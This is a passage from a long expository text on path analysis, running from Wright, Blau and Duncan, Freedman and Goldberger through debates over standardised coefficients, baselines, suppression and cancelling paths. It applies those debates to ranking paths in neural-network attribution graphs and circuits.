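The direct path is the strongest, by 0.005. It is also the least informative, because it combines every route that the diagram leaves out. If Blau and Duncan had measured, say, the father's useful acquaintances, some of the direct path's 0.115 might have moved to a new path, making the path through education the strongest.

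Duncan thought path analysis made interpretations explicit and consistent, so that later research could reject them. He did not present it as a way to discover causes. His defence of the method has some merit. The diagram has no arrow from the father's education to the son's first job or to his later occupation, so it implies that the father's education should have a correlation of 0.315 with the first job and 0.326 with the later occupation. The survey gave 0.332 and 0.322. A large discrepancy would have counted against the diagram. But only missing arrows provide such checks. If an analyst joins every pair of variables, the data don't constrain which way the arrows point.

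The statistician David Freedman (1987), in *As Others See Us*, argued that users of path analysis had stopped paying attention to its assumptions. His example was a book of the same name by Keith Hope, who compared social mobility in Scotland and the United States. Hope's diagram had arrows from a boy's IQ and his father's occupation to the boy's education, and from all three to the boy's own occupation. Freedman objected that the arrows, the linear equations and the independent errors were "inputs to the statistical analysis rather than outputs". Hope had justified his choice of variables by saying that boys bring cleverness, character and class to the social system, but he left out character because he had no comparable data. In an earlier article he had included personality and qualifications, and with those two variables in the model, the direct effect of education on occupation was 0.23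 instead of 0.47.

Freedman also asked what a direct effect means. Suppose Z affects Y both directly and through X. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter would have to raise Z while holding X fixed, but raising Z changes X. Freedman wanted to know what experiment the analyst had in mind and what it would hold constant.

The journal printed several replies in the same issue. Muthen (1987), in *Response to Freedman's Critique of Path Analysis*, called for better methodological training, while Rogosa (1987), in *Casual Models Do Not Support Scientific Conclusions*, took Freedman's side. Bullock, Harlow and Mulaik (1994) describe an older defence by Peter Bentler, who said that "cause" in these models refers only to a hypothesised process that nobody can observe. This definition makes the word harmless but removes the reason most readers care about the coefficients. Freedman himself accepted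 that Hope's data supported a rough and valuable insight, that neither country was close to a caste system, but he objected to going from there to a full path model.

### A good fit to the wrong model

A bad diagram can fit the data well, although some analysts hoped that a poor fit would expose it. The economist Arthur Goldberger (1977) examined such a case in *Pitfalls in the Resolution of IQ Inheritance*. The geneticists Rao, Morton and Yee had fitted a path model to eleven correlations between the IQs of relatives and measures of their homes, and reported "remarkable agreement" between the model and the data. They concluded that genes accounted for 67 per cent of the variance in children's IQ but only 21 per cent in adults'. They therefore suggested that educating parents might improve children's school performance more than preschool would.

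Goldberger found that they had used the wrong equation for one of the correlations. While correcting it, he noticed that he could write the model with seven unknowns instead of eight. The data could therefore determine only seven quantities, and infinitely many sets of values for the original eight fitted equally well. The weights leading to adult IQ were among those the data could not determine, so the data did not support the contrast between children and adults.

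The Honolulu group then changed the equation for identical twins who had grown up apart, most of whom had taken the tests as adults. This made the model determinate, but the adult estimates now depended on 19 pairs of twins. The group now estimated the weight from home environment to adult IQ at +0.71. Goldberger refitted the same model and got −0.78, and his solution fitted the data better (a chi-square of 2.61 against 6.45, where lower is better). He thought the negative sign quite implausible, but a researcher who ranked paths by the best-fitting coefficients would have had to accept it.

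He argued more generally that a mistaken diagram biases the estimates but may still fit the data. He also warned that adoptive parents, including those in Burks's study, were well above average in education and income. Their homes probably differed less from one another than homes in general, which would weaken the correlations between adopted children and their homes, so Wright's figure of 0.29 may be too low for the wider population.

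### What a known network settles

Most of these difficulties disappear when we study a trained network at the level of its units and weights. The program contains every arrow, so we don't have to infer any from correlations, and there is no unmeasured common cause. Niles's chain of causes can stop at the input and the weights, because once their values are fixed, their histories cannot affect the network's computation. Of the three main threats to a regression model that Freedman listed, nonlinearity remains, but measurement error and omitted variables do not arise.

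Experiments are also easy. Wright had to rely on adoption to separate home from heredity, but a network researcher can separate any two units by overwriting one of them. Researchers can even answer Freedman's question about direct effects by using path patching, in which they send a changed value of Z along the direct arrow while X keeps its previous value. This takes one extra run in a network and would be impossible in a survey of fathers and sons.

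These advantages belong to the complete diagram, which is far too large to read. To get a readable one, researchers have to choose units, and the choice can change which path is strongest. In the invented system with X, A, B and Y, the path through A contributes +0.72 and the path through B contributes −0.54. Suppose that an analyst describes the same two intermediate variables by their sum, S = A + B, and their difference, D = A − B. Since A and B respond to X with weights 0.9 and 0.6, S responds with weight 1.5 and D with weight 0.3. The equation for Y becomes

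Y = −0.05S + 0.85D + 0.10X

The path through S now contributes −0.075 and the path through D contributes +0.255. They still sum to 0.18, and the direct path still contributes 0.10. But the large negative contribution has almost vanished, and the strongest path contributes about a third of what it did before.

A nonlinear function such as ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each unit separately, which gives a reason to prefer A and B to their sum and difference. The residual stream of a transformer gives no such reason, because layers only read from it and add to it. Learned features also depend on choices made in training. Mazur and colleagues trained their transcoders for FLUX.1 with a penalty on feature activity, the size of which is set by the researcher. They also gave each transcoder the current step of the image-generation process. Without this information, the transcoders for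 text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

### How far a replacement model follows the original

A replacement model for a single prompt gives exactly the same output as the original network. The frozen attention patterns and the added error terms guarantee this match, so it is not strong evidence for the model's diagram.

A replacement that exactly matches the original computation may stop matching after an intervention. Suppose that an MLP unit doubles its input, so that an input of 1 gives 2. The transcoder multiplies by 1.5 instead, and the researcher adds the missing 0.5 as a fixed error term so that the outputs match. If the researcher then sets the input to 0, the original unit gives 0 but the replacement gives 0.5. They differ because the diagram treats the error as an independent cause, although it depends on the input.

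The condition that answered Niles matters again here. An error term has no arrows leading into it, yet it varies with other things in the diagram. The same is true of a frozen attention pattern, which in the original network would respond to a change in earlier features. The error term also resembles Wright's D, the "developmental irregularity" in guinea pigs, which was a name for the variation left unexplained. A network researcher can at least measure how much the error term contributes.

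Finding out how much the assumptions matter therefore requires experiments on the original network. In the language models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the replacement model matched the original closely for one layer after an intervention and then diverged from it.

For image generation, Mazur and colleagues changed selected features and looked at the finished picture. They substituted a transcoder only in the MLP that contained the feature and let the rest of the generator run normally, including 41 later blocks that their graphs don't cover. In one test, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together. Annotators judged the pictures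 without knowing which came from an intervention.

This is good evidence that the graphs contain causal information that simple co-activation lacks, but weaker evidence about how often a graph is right. The researchers had inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, and they pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The case studies are therefore not a random sample, although the researchers did not select graphs by whether the intervention later worked, which would have introduced much more bias.

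### Several circuits for one behaviour

Goldberger's problem of equally good solutions also has a counterpart in networks. The weights are known, but more than one smaller circuit may account for the behaviour researchers want to explain. Suppose a network answers "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5, and both units copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1. A circuit containing only h₁ or only h₂ gives the right answer for either value. Someone who stops searching once a circuit reproduces the behaviour will report whichever one they happened to find.

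An intervention can reveal the mistake. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets h₁ to 0, the circuit with only h₁ predicts "no", but the network still outputs "yes". Setting h₂ to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only h₂. Wright could not have run these tests with his correlations.

But interventions don't always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for matching parts of the network. More than one algorithm had a match, and the same algorithm could match different parts. Nobody can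 make a complete list for a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

There is some evidence that different methods can agree, since analyses using learned features and ordinary neurons both found the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. This makes it less likely that the Texas step comes from one choice of units, although the two results came from different models.

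Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is a reasonable standard for a circuit, but it does not justify a ranking of paths. The diagram with A and B and the diagram with S and D give identical predictions for every change in X, and for every change in the intermediate variables once it is converted from one diagram's variables to the other's. However, the strongest path and its strength differ between the two diagrams.

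## How the choice of scale and baseline changes which path is strongest

Two analysts who agree on a diagram and every weight in it can still disagree about which path is strongest, because they measure strength on different scales. Users of path analysis have argued about which scale to use since the 1950s. Neural network researchers face a similar choice when they pick a baseline or average over inputs.

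### Tukey's objection

A path coefficient is a path regression (an unstandardised coefficient) rescaled by the standard deviations of cause and effect, so it mixes how strongly the cause acts with how much it happened to vary in the sample. In 1954 the statistician John Tukey criticised Wright's use of standardised coefficients and pointed out the advantages of unstandardised ones. Turner and Stevens (1959), in *The Regression Analysis of Causal Paths*, followed him and wanted path regressions to replace path coefficients throughout. They noted that Wright had used unstandardised coefficients, and the term "path regression", in 1921, though he generally favoured the standardised form.

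Suppose a botanist studies how two fertilisers affect the number of seeds a plant produces. Each gram of nitrogen adds 2 cm² of leaf, and each cm² of leaf adds 3 seeds, so the nitrogen path adds 6 seeds per gram. Each gram of phosphorus adds 5 cm of root, and each cm of root adds 2 seeds, so the phosphorus path adds 10 seeds per gram. The amounts of the two fertilisers vary independently, and everything else that affects the number of seeds adds 1,200 to the variance of that number. The botanist visits two fields that differ only in how unevenly the farmer spread the nitrogen.

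| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of nitrogen | 5 g | 2 g |
| Standard deviation of phosphorus | 2 g | 2 g |
| Standard deviation of seeds | 50 | 41.8 |
| Nitrogen path, standardised | 6 × 5 / 50 = 0.60 | 6 × 2 / 41.8 = 0.29 |
| Phosphorus path, standardised | 10 × 2 / 50 = 0.40 | 10 × 2 / 41.8 = 0.48 |

The nitrogen path is the strongest in the first field and the phosphorus path in the second, even though each fertiliser has the same effect per gram on a plant in both fields. The amount of phosphorus also varies equally in both, but the strength of its path rises from 0.40 to 0.48 because the number of seeds per plant varies less in the second field.

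Williams (2015), in *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, compares two populations in a system of four variables, X₁ to X₄. The populations have the same unstandardised weights and residual variances, but the standard deviation of X₁ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. This difference alone changes every correlation and every path coefficient. The coefficient from X₁ to X₄ rises from 0.090 to 0.167 and the one from X₂ to X₄ from 0.145 to 0.160, so their order reverses.

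In a linear system, standardising never changes the order of paths that share a start and an end, so the objection does not apply to them. It can change the order when someone compares paths from different causes. In his example, four paths lead from X₁ to X₄, and multiplying the unstandardised weights along each gives 30 for the direct path and 18, 18 and 12 for the others. Standardising multiplies all four products by the standard deviation of X₁ divided by that of X₄, so the direct path comes first in both populations.

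### Wright's reply

In *Path Coefficients and Path Regressions* (1960), Wright complained that his critics treated the two forms as alternatives, when he thought researchers needed both. A path regression gives the result of a fixed change in the cause, while a path coefficient describes how much the cause matters given how much it varies in a particular population. He quoted his 1921 statement of purpose, which included finding how far each cause determines the "variation of a given effect". He also thought the algebra was simpler in standardised form, even for someone who wanted only path regressions.

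On this view, both rankings of the fertilisers are correct. A farmer who can add one more gram of fertiliser should choose phosphorus, while someone who wants to know why plants in the first field differ so much should look at the nitrogen.

Wright had accepted the critics' main point long before they made it. In 1931 he explained that he could not apply a path coefficient from Burks's adopted children to the children raised by their own parents, because only the "concrete" regression coefficient was "directly transferable".

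In sociology, Hubert Blalock sided with Tukey. According to a review in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, his 1964 book on causal inference relied on slopes instead of correlations. Robert McGinnis objected that the choice hardly mattered, since multiplying a correlation by a single number turns it into a slope. Blalock (1967), in *Causal Inferences, Closed Populations, and Measures of Association*, replied that this number is a ratio of standard deviations "peculiar to each population". Comparing populations by their correlations alone is therefore likely to mislead.

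Path regressions are also hard to compare, because different causes usually come in different units. Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, illustrate this with the regrowth of Californian shrubland after wildfires. Counting direct and indirect effects, plant cover falls by 7.32 percentage points for each unit of fire severity and rises by 0.050 points for each metre of elevation. Severity looks far more important with elevation in metres, but elevation looks more important in kilometres, because its coefficient becomes 50. Blalock thought units less troublesome than standard deviations because they are a matter of definition, as when 100 pennies make a dollar. That helps when comparing the same path in two populations, but not when comparing the effects of elevation and fire severity.

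Standardising makes the effects of elevation and severity comparable, and puts elevation slightly ahead (0.414 against −0.386). But it assumes that one standard deviation of elevation is in some sense equivalent to one of severity. Grace and Bollen therefore suggest a third scale, on which the researcher chooses a "relevant range" for each variable. Moving severity across its whole range lowers plant cover by 19 per cent of cover's range, and moving elevation across its whole range raises cover by 21.9 per cent, which they regard as roughly equal effects. The ranges are also debatable (they let cover run to 270 per cent, because overlapping plants had reached that in other years), but readers can see them and object.

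Hargens (1976), in *A Note On Standardized Coefficients as Structural Parameters*, thought that much of the case against standardising rested on specious reasoning. He argued that theory sometimes calls for standardised coefficients, and that the real issue was which scale to use for each variable. For example, if employers care how an applicant's schooling compares with other applicants', a standard deviation of schooling may be a better unit than a year.

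This exchange assumed linear relations. When a relation is curved, even the unstandardised slope of a fitted line depends on the population. In Freedman's example, Y = X², and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0 when X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, but a slope of 1 when X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, although the mechanism is the same. Most neural networks are nonlinear, so their weights alone are not enough to rank their paths.

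### Weights, activations and averages

The closest equivalent of a path regression in a network is the product of the raw weights along a path. Single weights are a poor guide to strength because they depend on how each unit is scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. The ranking of individual weights could change completely, but the product along every path from input to output would stay the same.

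Attribution graphs multiply weights by activations. A feature with a weight of 2 into the output and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3 contributes 1.5. The first has the stronger connection, but the second did more to produce this output. Tukey objected to this kind of measure because it mixes the strength of a connection with how active the cause happens to be. It is still the right measure for explaining a single output, because the researcher wants to know what happened on that prompt. The objection applies when someone treats the ranking as a description of how the model works in general.

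To draw general conclusions, researchers often average contributions over many inputs, and the ranking of paths then depends on how they average. Suppose one path contributes +4 on half of the images and −4 on the other half, while another contributes +1 on all of them. The first path is stronger on every image. If we average the signed contributions, the first path gets 0 and the second ranks higher with 1. If we average their absolute sizes, the first ranks higher, with 4 against 1. Liu and colleagues found this kind of variation in an image transformer, where patterns of contributions from pairs of attention heads changed in size and sometimes in sign across 50 images of pill bottles.

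Wright's path coefficients are a kind of dataset average. In a linear network with the average input as the baseline, the root mean square of a path's contributions across the dataset is the absolute product of its weights times the standard deviation of its input. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the output gives the absolute product of Wright's path coefficients. So a network researcher who averages contributions this way gets the same dependence on the population that Tukey criticised, even though every weight is known.

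### The baseline

A path's contribution measures the effect of changing the input from a baseline to its actual value, so changing the baseline can reorder paths, even in a linear network. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1. One path starts at a pixel with value 0.9 and has a weight product of 1, and another starts at a pixel with value 0.4 and has a weight product of 1.5. With a black baseline, their contributions are 0.9 and 0.6. With a white baseline, they are −0.1 and −0.9. The first path's contribution is now the smaller in magnitude because its pixel is already almost white.

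In a nonlinear network, changing the baseline can also reorder paths that share both a start and an end, which standardising can never do in a linear system. Suppose again that x affects y through h = ReLU(x − 1), with a weight of 2 from h to y, and through a direct arrow of weight −1. Let the actual input be 1.5. From a baseline of 0, the path through h contributes +1 and the direct path contributes −1.5, so the direct path is stronger. From a baseline of 1, the path through h still contributes +1, because h is 0 at both baselines, but the direct path contributes only −0.5, so the path through h is stronger.

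Methods for language models also have baselines, though some are implicit. Multiplying a feature's activation by its weight implicitly compares the feature with the same feature switched off. In path patching, the comparison prompt is the baseline. If a researcher patches the Dallas prompt with one that names Miami instead, the paths that carry only the request for a capital have the same values in both prompts, so they get no credit even if they are necessary for the answer.

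Liu and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters in a digit classifier, using 1,012 images of handwritten 3s. They ranked the 16,384 paths from one neuron in the first hidden layer to the output for the digit 3, first with their usual black baseline and then with a grey image, a white image and the average of all the validation images. For each alternative, they measured what fraction of the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 paths under the black baseline stayed in the corresponding list. The overlap was generally about 0.8 or higher, so most of the strongest paths remained near the top. But an overlap of 0.8 in the top ten means that two of the ten paths differ, and the overlap doesn't show whether the strongest path stayed the same.

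The signs were stable on most images, but on a few, nearly all the paths changed sign at once. This happened when the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines. If the activation is 1 on the black image, 2 on the actual image and 3 on the grey one, it rises by 1 from black but falls by 1 from grey. All the paths start from this neuron, so they reverse together. Liu and colleagues see this as the result of asking a different question, about what the paths contribute when the neuron's activity falls instead of rises. They are right, but on those images the statement "this path raises the output" will mislead a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

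The test is also a weak check of whether the ranking is stable. If the local derivatives after the neuron stayed constant, changing the baseline would multiply every path's contribution by the same number and would not change their order. The overlap therefore measures only the effect of nonlinearity after that neuron. Paths from different pixels could change rank more often, as in the two-pixel example. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out nearly half of the images for each comparison, because the neuron was inactive all the way from the baseline to the image and every contribution was exactly zero.

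They ran a second test on a model of the mouse retina, in which 256 paths connect a film to the response of a nerve cell. They ranked the paths under two baselines, the film's average image and a uniform grey screen of the same average brightness, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. This is reassuring for that model, though the two baselines are rather similar.

### How finely to divide the network

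Even with a fixed scale and baseline, the ranking of paths depends on what counts as one unit. The contributions of the paths through a unit add up to the unit's contribution, so splitting a unit divides that total among several paths, and merging units adds their contributions together.

In the invented system with X, A, B and Y, suppose A turns out to be two identical units, each with half of A's weight into Y. Or suppose an analyst with a coarser diagram treats A and B as a single block.

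| Diagram | Path contributions | Strongest path |
|---|---|---|
| A and B separate | +0.72, −0.54, +0.10 | Through A, +0.72 |
| A split into two units | +0.36, +0.36, −0.54, +0.10 | Through B, −0.54 |
| A and B merged | +0.18, +0.10 | Through the block, +0.18 |

The total effect is +0.28 in both diagrams, and X, A, B and Y behave the same way in each, but the strongest path raises Y in the first and lowers it in the second. If A consisted of ten identical units, each would contribute 0.072, and all ten paths would rank below the direct one. Ranking single paths therefore favours mechanisms concentrated in a few units over equally powerful ones spread across many.

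Liu and colleagues' analysis of the image transformer is a real example. They chose two layers at a time and sorted the paths by whether they passed through an attention head in each layer or bypassed the heads through the residual stream. When they chose layers 1 and 5, or layers 5 and 10, the largest share of the output for pill bottles went through the heads of layer 5. When they chose layers 1 and 10, the paths that bypassed the heads in both layers carried nearly the whole output, which by itself would suggest that attention heads hardly matter. But those paths included ones that went through layer 5's heads, because this analysis sorted paths only by what they did at layers 1 and 10.

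Researchers can recover a mechanism spread over many units by adding up its paths before ranking them. In the ten-unit example, this restores A's contribution of 0.72. The ranking then depends on how the paths are grouped, and a group that included both A and B would hide that they work against each other. A pipeline like that of Arora and colleagues offers some protection because it tries to keep opposing paths in separate groups.

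## Suppression and cancellation in path models

When two paths from the same cause push an outcome in opposite directions, the total effect can be much smaller than the effect along the strongest path, or even zero. Psychologists often call this suppression, but they also use the word when a variable with no influence on the outcome improves a prediction of it. The two situations can produce identical correlations, although only the first involves opposing effects.

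### Horst's suppressor

According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), the psychologist Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable can be uncorrelated with an outcome and still help to predict it, because it correlates with other predictors. He named such variables suppressors because they suppress the variation in other predictors that is unrelated to the outcome.

Horst's best-known example comes from the selection of American pilots in the Second World War. Tests of mechanical, numerical and spatial ability predicted success in training, while a test of verbal ability hardly did. But the other tests used pencil and paper, so good readers scored higher on them than their mechanical, numerical and spatial abilities warranted. Giving the verbal score a negative weight corrected for this and improved the prediction.

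Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Suppose that spatial and verbal ability are independent, that a candidate's score on the spatial test is 0.8 times spatial ability plus 0.6 times verbal ability, and that only spatial ability helps a pilot, with a weight of 0.4 (all variables are standardised). The test then correlates 0.32 with success, and verbal ability correlates 0 with it. The best prediction from the two is

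predicted success = 0.5 × test score − 0.3 × verbal ability

Half the test score equals 0.4 times spatial ability plus 0.3 times verbal ability, so subtracting 0.3 times verbal ability leaves only the spatial part. This raises the share of variance that the equation predicts from 10 to 16 per cent. The weight of −0.3 on verbal ability doesn't mean that good readers make bad pilots.

In 1974 Anthony Conger widened the definition of a suppressor to any variable whose inclusion increases the regression weight of another predictor. This added two types. In negative suppression, a variable that correlates positively with the outcome receives a negative weight. In reciprocal suppression, two predictors each correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, and including either one increases the other's weight.

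The invented system with X, A, B and Y shows Conger's reciprocal pattern once we reverse the scale of B. A alone predicts 16 per cent of the variance of Y and B alone 17 per cent, but together they predict 72 per cent. Each masks much of the other's influence because both rise with X but have opposite effects on Y. Conger's definition therefore covers real opposing effects as well as Horst's statistical correction.

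### Intelligence, boredom and errors

In 1979, Robert McFatter described a hypothetical assembly line. Among equally bored workers, the more intelligent ones make fewer errors. But more intelligent workers also get bored more easily, and bored workers make more errors. Suppose intelligence affects boredom with a weight of 0.6, boredom affects errors with a weight of 0.5, and intelligence affects errors directly with a weight of −0.3. The path through boredom contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3, which cancels the direct path, so the total effect of intelligence on errors is zero.

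These weights give the same correlations as in the pilot example, with intelligence in place of verbal ability, boredom in place of the test score and errors in place of success, so the regression weights are also the same. Here, however, the −0.3 is a real effect. If the employer kept everyone equally interested in the work, the more intelligent workers would make fewer errors. An employer who knew only the total effect would conclude that intelligence made no difference and would miss this opportunity.

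David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood explained in 2000 why data alone cannot separate such cases. Let c be the slope when we predict Y from X alone, and c′ the slope of X when we add a third variable, M. Let b be the slope of M in that second equation, and a the slope when we predict M from X. Then

c − c′ = ab

For standardised variables, this equation is a rearrangement of the one from which Wright's rule follows. It holds in any linear regression, whichever way the arrows point. If X causes M and M causes Y, M is a mediator, ab is the indirect effect of X, and c is the total effect of X. If M causes both X and Y, M is a confounder, ab is the distortion it produces, and c′ is the total effect of X. In both cases, if ab and c′ have opposite signs, adding M to the regression either increases the size of X's weight or reverses its sign, which counts as suppression.

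In an example of confounding, bigger fires bring more fire engines and cause more damage, while the engines reduce the damage. With the same three weights as before, the number of engines is uncorrelated with the damage, even though each extra engine reduces it.

| X | M | Y | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability | Test score | Success as a pilot | None |
| Intelligence | Boredom | Errors | −0.30 directly, +0.30 through boredom, 0 in total |
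| Fire engines | Size of fire | Damage | −0.30 |

The regression results are identical in all three rows. An analyst who mistook the pilots' test score for a mediator would report that verbal ability improves flying by 0.30 through the test and worsens it by 0.30 directly, although neither path exists. The test and success share an unmeasured cause, spatial ability, which creates a false effect of the test on success. Because the true total effect is zero, the regression also produces a false direct effect of equal size and opposite sign. Randomising X doesn't prevent the mistake, because M still isn't randomised. Opposing paths in survey data may therefore mean that the diagram is wrong.

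### Total, direct and specific effects

Sociologists began to separate effects systematically in the early 1970s. Alwin and Hauser (1975), in *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, noted that earlier treatments, including one by Duncan in 1966, had not distinguished total effects from correlations. They described a way to split a total effect by fitting a series of regressions, without multiplying coefficients along paths.

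Their example used data on American men aged 35 to 44 in 1962 to estimate how a father's occupational status affects his son's income. The first regression included only the father's occupational status, the father's education and the number of siblings. The coefficient on the father's status was 0.1746, which is its total effect. Adding the son's education reduced the coefficient to 0.0903, so 0.0843 of the effect ran through the son's education. Adding the son's occupation as well reduced it to 0.0492, which is the direct effect. A further calculation split the 0.0843 into two parts.

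| Path from father's status to son's income | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Through education, then occupation | 0.0512 | 29% |
| Direct | 0.0492 | 28% |
| Through occupation only | 0.0411 | 24% |
| Through education only | 0.0331 | 19% |

Alwin and Hauser concluded that nearly half the effect arose because high-status fathers had better-educated sons. They got this figure by adding the two paths that begin with education, one of which is the weakest of the four. They also hoped researchers would not respond by generating "vast quantities of uninteresting or meaningless components".

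The subtraction method can hide cancellation. The drop of 0.0843 is the sum of every path that begins with education, so it would be the same if one path contributed +0.50 and the other −0.4157. Detecting this requires specific indirect effects, which are the contributions of particular paths. In 1987 Kenneth Bollen described a general matrix method for calculating them. The analyst sets the coefficients on the unwanted arrows to zero, recalculates the total effects, and compares them with the originals. If B is the matrix of signed coefficients among the dependent variables, their total effects on one another are (I − B)⁻¹ − I. Ameisen and colleagues' ranking for attribution graphs uses the same formula with absolute values, so opposing paths add up instead of cancelling.

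*The Logical Status of Suppressor Variables* (1973) had already warned social scientists that the absence of a relationship can be as spurious as its presence. Many psychologists nevertheless adopted a procedure that made opposing paths hard to find. The best-known version, which Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986, first required researchers to show that X is related to Y. A researcher studying McFatter's assembly line would find no such relationship and stop before looking at boredom.

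Kenny and two colleagues wrote in 1998 that the two middle steps, which test the arrows into and out of the mediator, were the essential ones. Xinshu Zhao, John Lynch and Qimei Chen argued in 2010 that the only requirement should be a statistically significant indirect effect. They called the case of opposite signs competitive mediation, while MacKinnon and others call it inconsistent mediation.

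The old rule could also miss mediation when nothing cancelled. Suppose X affects Y only through M, and both arrows have a weight of 0.3, so the total effect is 0.09. At the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs nearly 1,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the total effect, but only about 120 for the same chance of detecting both arrows.

The later authors were right to drop the rule, but it did offer some protection. In the pilot example, it would have stopped the analyst at the first step because the total effect was zero. Without it, the analyst could publish the false paths as a case of competitive mediation. Reporting an indirect effect therefore requires evidence that M affects Y, such as an experiment that changes M.

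### Net and gross effects

Percentages of the total effect make sense for the fathers and sons because all four contributions are positive. Alwin and Hauser pointed out in a footnote that when some contributions are negative, a single one can be larger than the total. They suggested dividing each contribution by the sum of the absolute values instead.

In the invented system, the net effect is the sum of the path contributions, 0.28. The gross effect is the sum of their absolute values, 1.36. The cancellation ratio, which is the gross effect divided by the absolute net effect, is 4.9 here. It would be 1 if all the contributions had the same sign.

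| Path | Contribution | Share of net effect | Share of gross effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→A→Y | +0.72 | 257% | 53% |
| X→B→Y | −0.54 | −193% | 40% |
| X→Y | +0.10 | 36% | 7% |

The strongest path equals 257 per cent of the net effect. The phrase "the share of the effect that this path explains" is therefore misleading, because a share of a whole cannot exceed 100 per cent. The gross shares avoid this problem but give the impression that A and B act in the same direction.

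If the strongest path has more than half of the gross effect, the net effect must have the same sign as that path, because all the others together are too weak to reverse it. The path through A has slightly more than half. If three paths contributed +0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, the strongest would have only 45 per cent of the gross effect, and the net effect would be −0.1, which is opposite in sign to the strongest path.

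A high cancellation ratio also magnifies errors. If an analyst overestimates the path through A by 10 per cent, the estimated net effect will be 26 per cent too high.

The ratio and the strongest path both depend on the diagram's units, but in different ways. Splitting A into identical units can change which path is strongest, but the gross effect stays at 1.36. In the diagram that replaces A and B with their sum and difference, S and D, the ratio is 1.5. Merging A and B into one block cancels their effects inside the block, so the ratio falls to 1. A low ratio may therefore mean only that opposing mechanisms share a node.

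Similar cancellation occurs when the method divides up variance. For the 100 feral pigeons, the squared coefficients sum to 1.675 and the joint terms sum to −0.675, which brings the total to 1. More than a third of the negative sum comes from one pair of periods. Birds that gained a lot between days 2 and 8 tended to gain less between days 14 and 20 (a correlation of −0.316), which gives a joint term of −0.244.

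The figures in *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* also show that the largest squared coefficient can be a poor guide to a part's effect on the variance. Growth between days 14 and 20 has the largest squared coefficient, 0.584, but its joint terms with the other four parts add up to −0.573. If every bird had gained the same weight in that period, and the other parts had stayed as they were, the variance of final weight would have fallen by only about 1 per cent. Equalising growth between days 8 and 14 instead, which has a squared coefficient of 0.437, would have reduced the variance by 20 per cent.

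In practice, the other parts might not stay as they were. The textbook appendix interprets the negative correlations as compensatory growth, in which fast early growth leads to slower growth later. If that is right, changing growth in one period would also change growth in others. Weighing errors could create a similar pattern, because if a bird's recorded weight on day 14 is too high, its recorded gain will be too high before that day and too low after it. But such errors only affect correlations between neighbouring periods, and the strongest negative correlation is between periods that are not neighbours.

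### The pill and thrombosis

Opposing paths are also a problem for philosophical theories of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the central idea of one family of theories is that causes raise the probability of their effects. On this view, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to develop it than non-smokers, even though many smokers never do.

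Germund Hesslow raised an objection in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If pregnancy is the greater risk, women who take the pill may be less likely to develop thrombosis than women who don't, and the pill would then lower the probability of something it sometimes causes.

Suppose that in one year thrombosis affects 2 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, 20 in 10,000 who are pregnant, and 6 in 10,000 who take the pill. Suppose also that the pill always works, and that half of the women would become pregnant without it. Their average risk without the pill is 11 in 10,000, so the pill lowers it by 5. The chemical raises the risk by 4, and preventing pregnancies lowers it by 9. If only two in nine of the women would have become pregnant, preventing pregnancies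 would lower the risk by 4, and the pill would have no net effect on the number of cases. In both scenarios, the pill raises the risk by 4 in 10,000 for women who would not have become pregnant without it.

A defender of the probabilistic theory can reply that we should compare women with the same pregnancy status. Among women who are not pregnant, the pill raises the risk from 2 to 6, as the theory requires. But this comparison ignores the fact that the pill also prevents pregnancy. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the net effect in her own circumstances, while a doctor looking for the cause of a particular clot needs the effect along one path.

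Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, uses the thrombosis case, among several others, to question whether there is a single causal relation for philosophers to analyse. He argues that they should aim to capture the many ways in which events can be bound together. On that view, "the pill causes thrombosis" and "the pill prevents thrombosis" can both be true, because they describe different relations. Likewise, it can be true that the strongest path from an input raises an output even though the input as a whole lowers it.

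### Faithfulness

An exact balance between two paths seems like a remarkable coincidence, and many methods for discovering causes assume that it never happens. These methods try to infer the diagram from data, partly by looking for unrelated variables, and they need an assumption called faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013, *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*) call data faithful to a diagram if they contain no independences other than those the diagram implies. Under this assumption, two variables with an arrow between them cannot look unrelated merely because their paths cancel.

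McFatter's workers violate this assumption. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, would find no correlation between intelligence and errors, so it would remove the arrow between them. It would also find that the two are related among equally bored workers. Two independent causes of boredom would produce this pattern, so the algorithm would infer that errors cause boredom.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. Let X₁ affect X₂ with weight a₁₂, X₂ affect X₃ with weight a₂₃, and X₁ affect X₃ directly with weight a₁₃. X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated only if

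a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0

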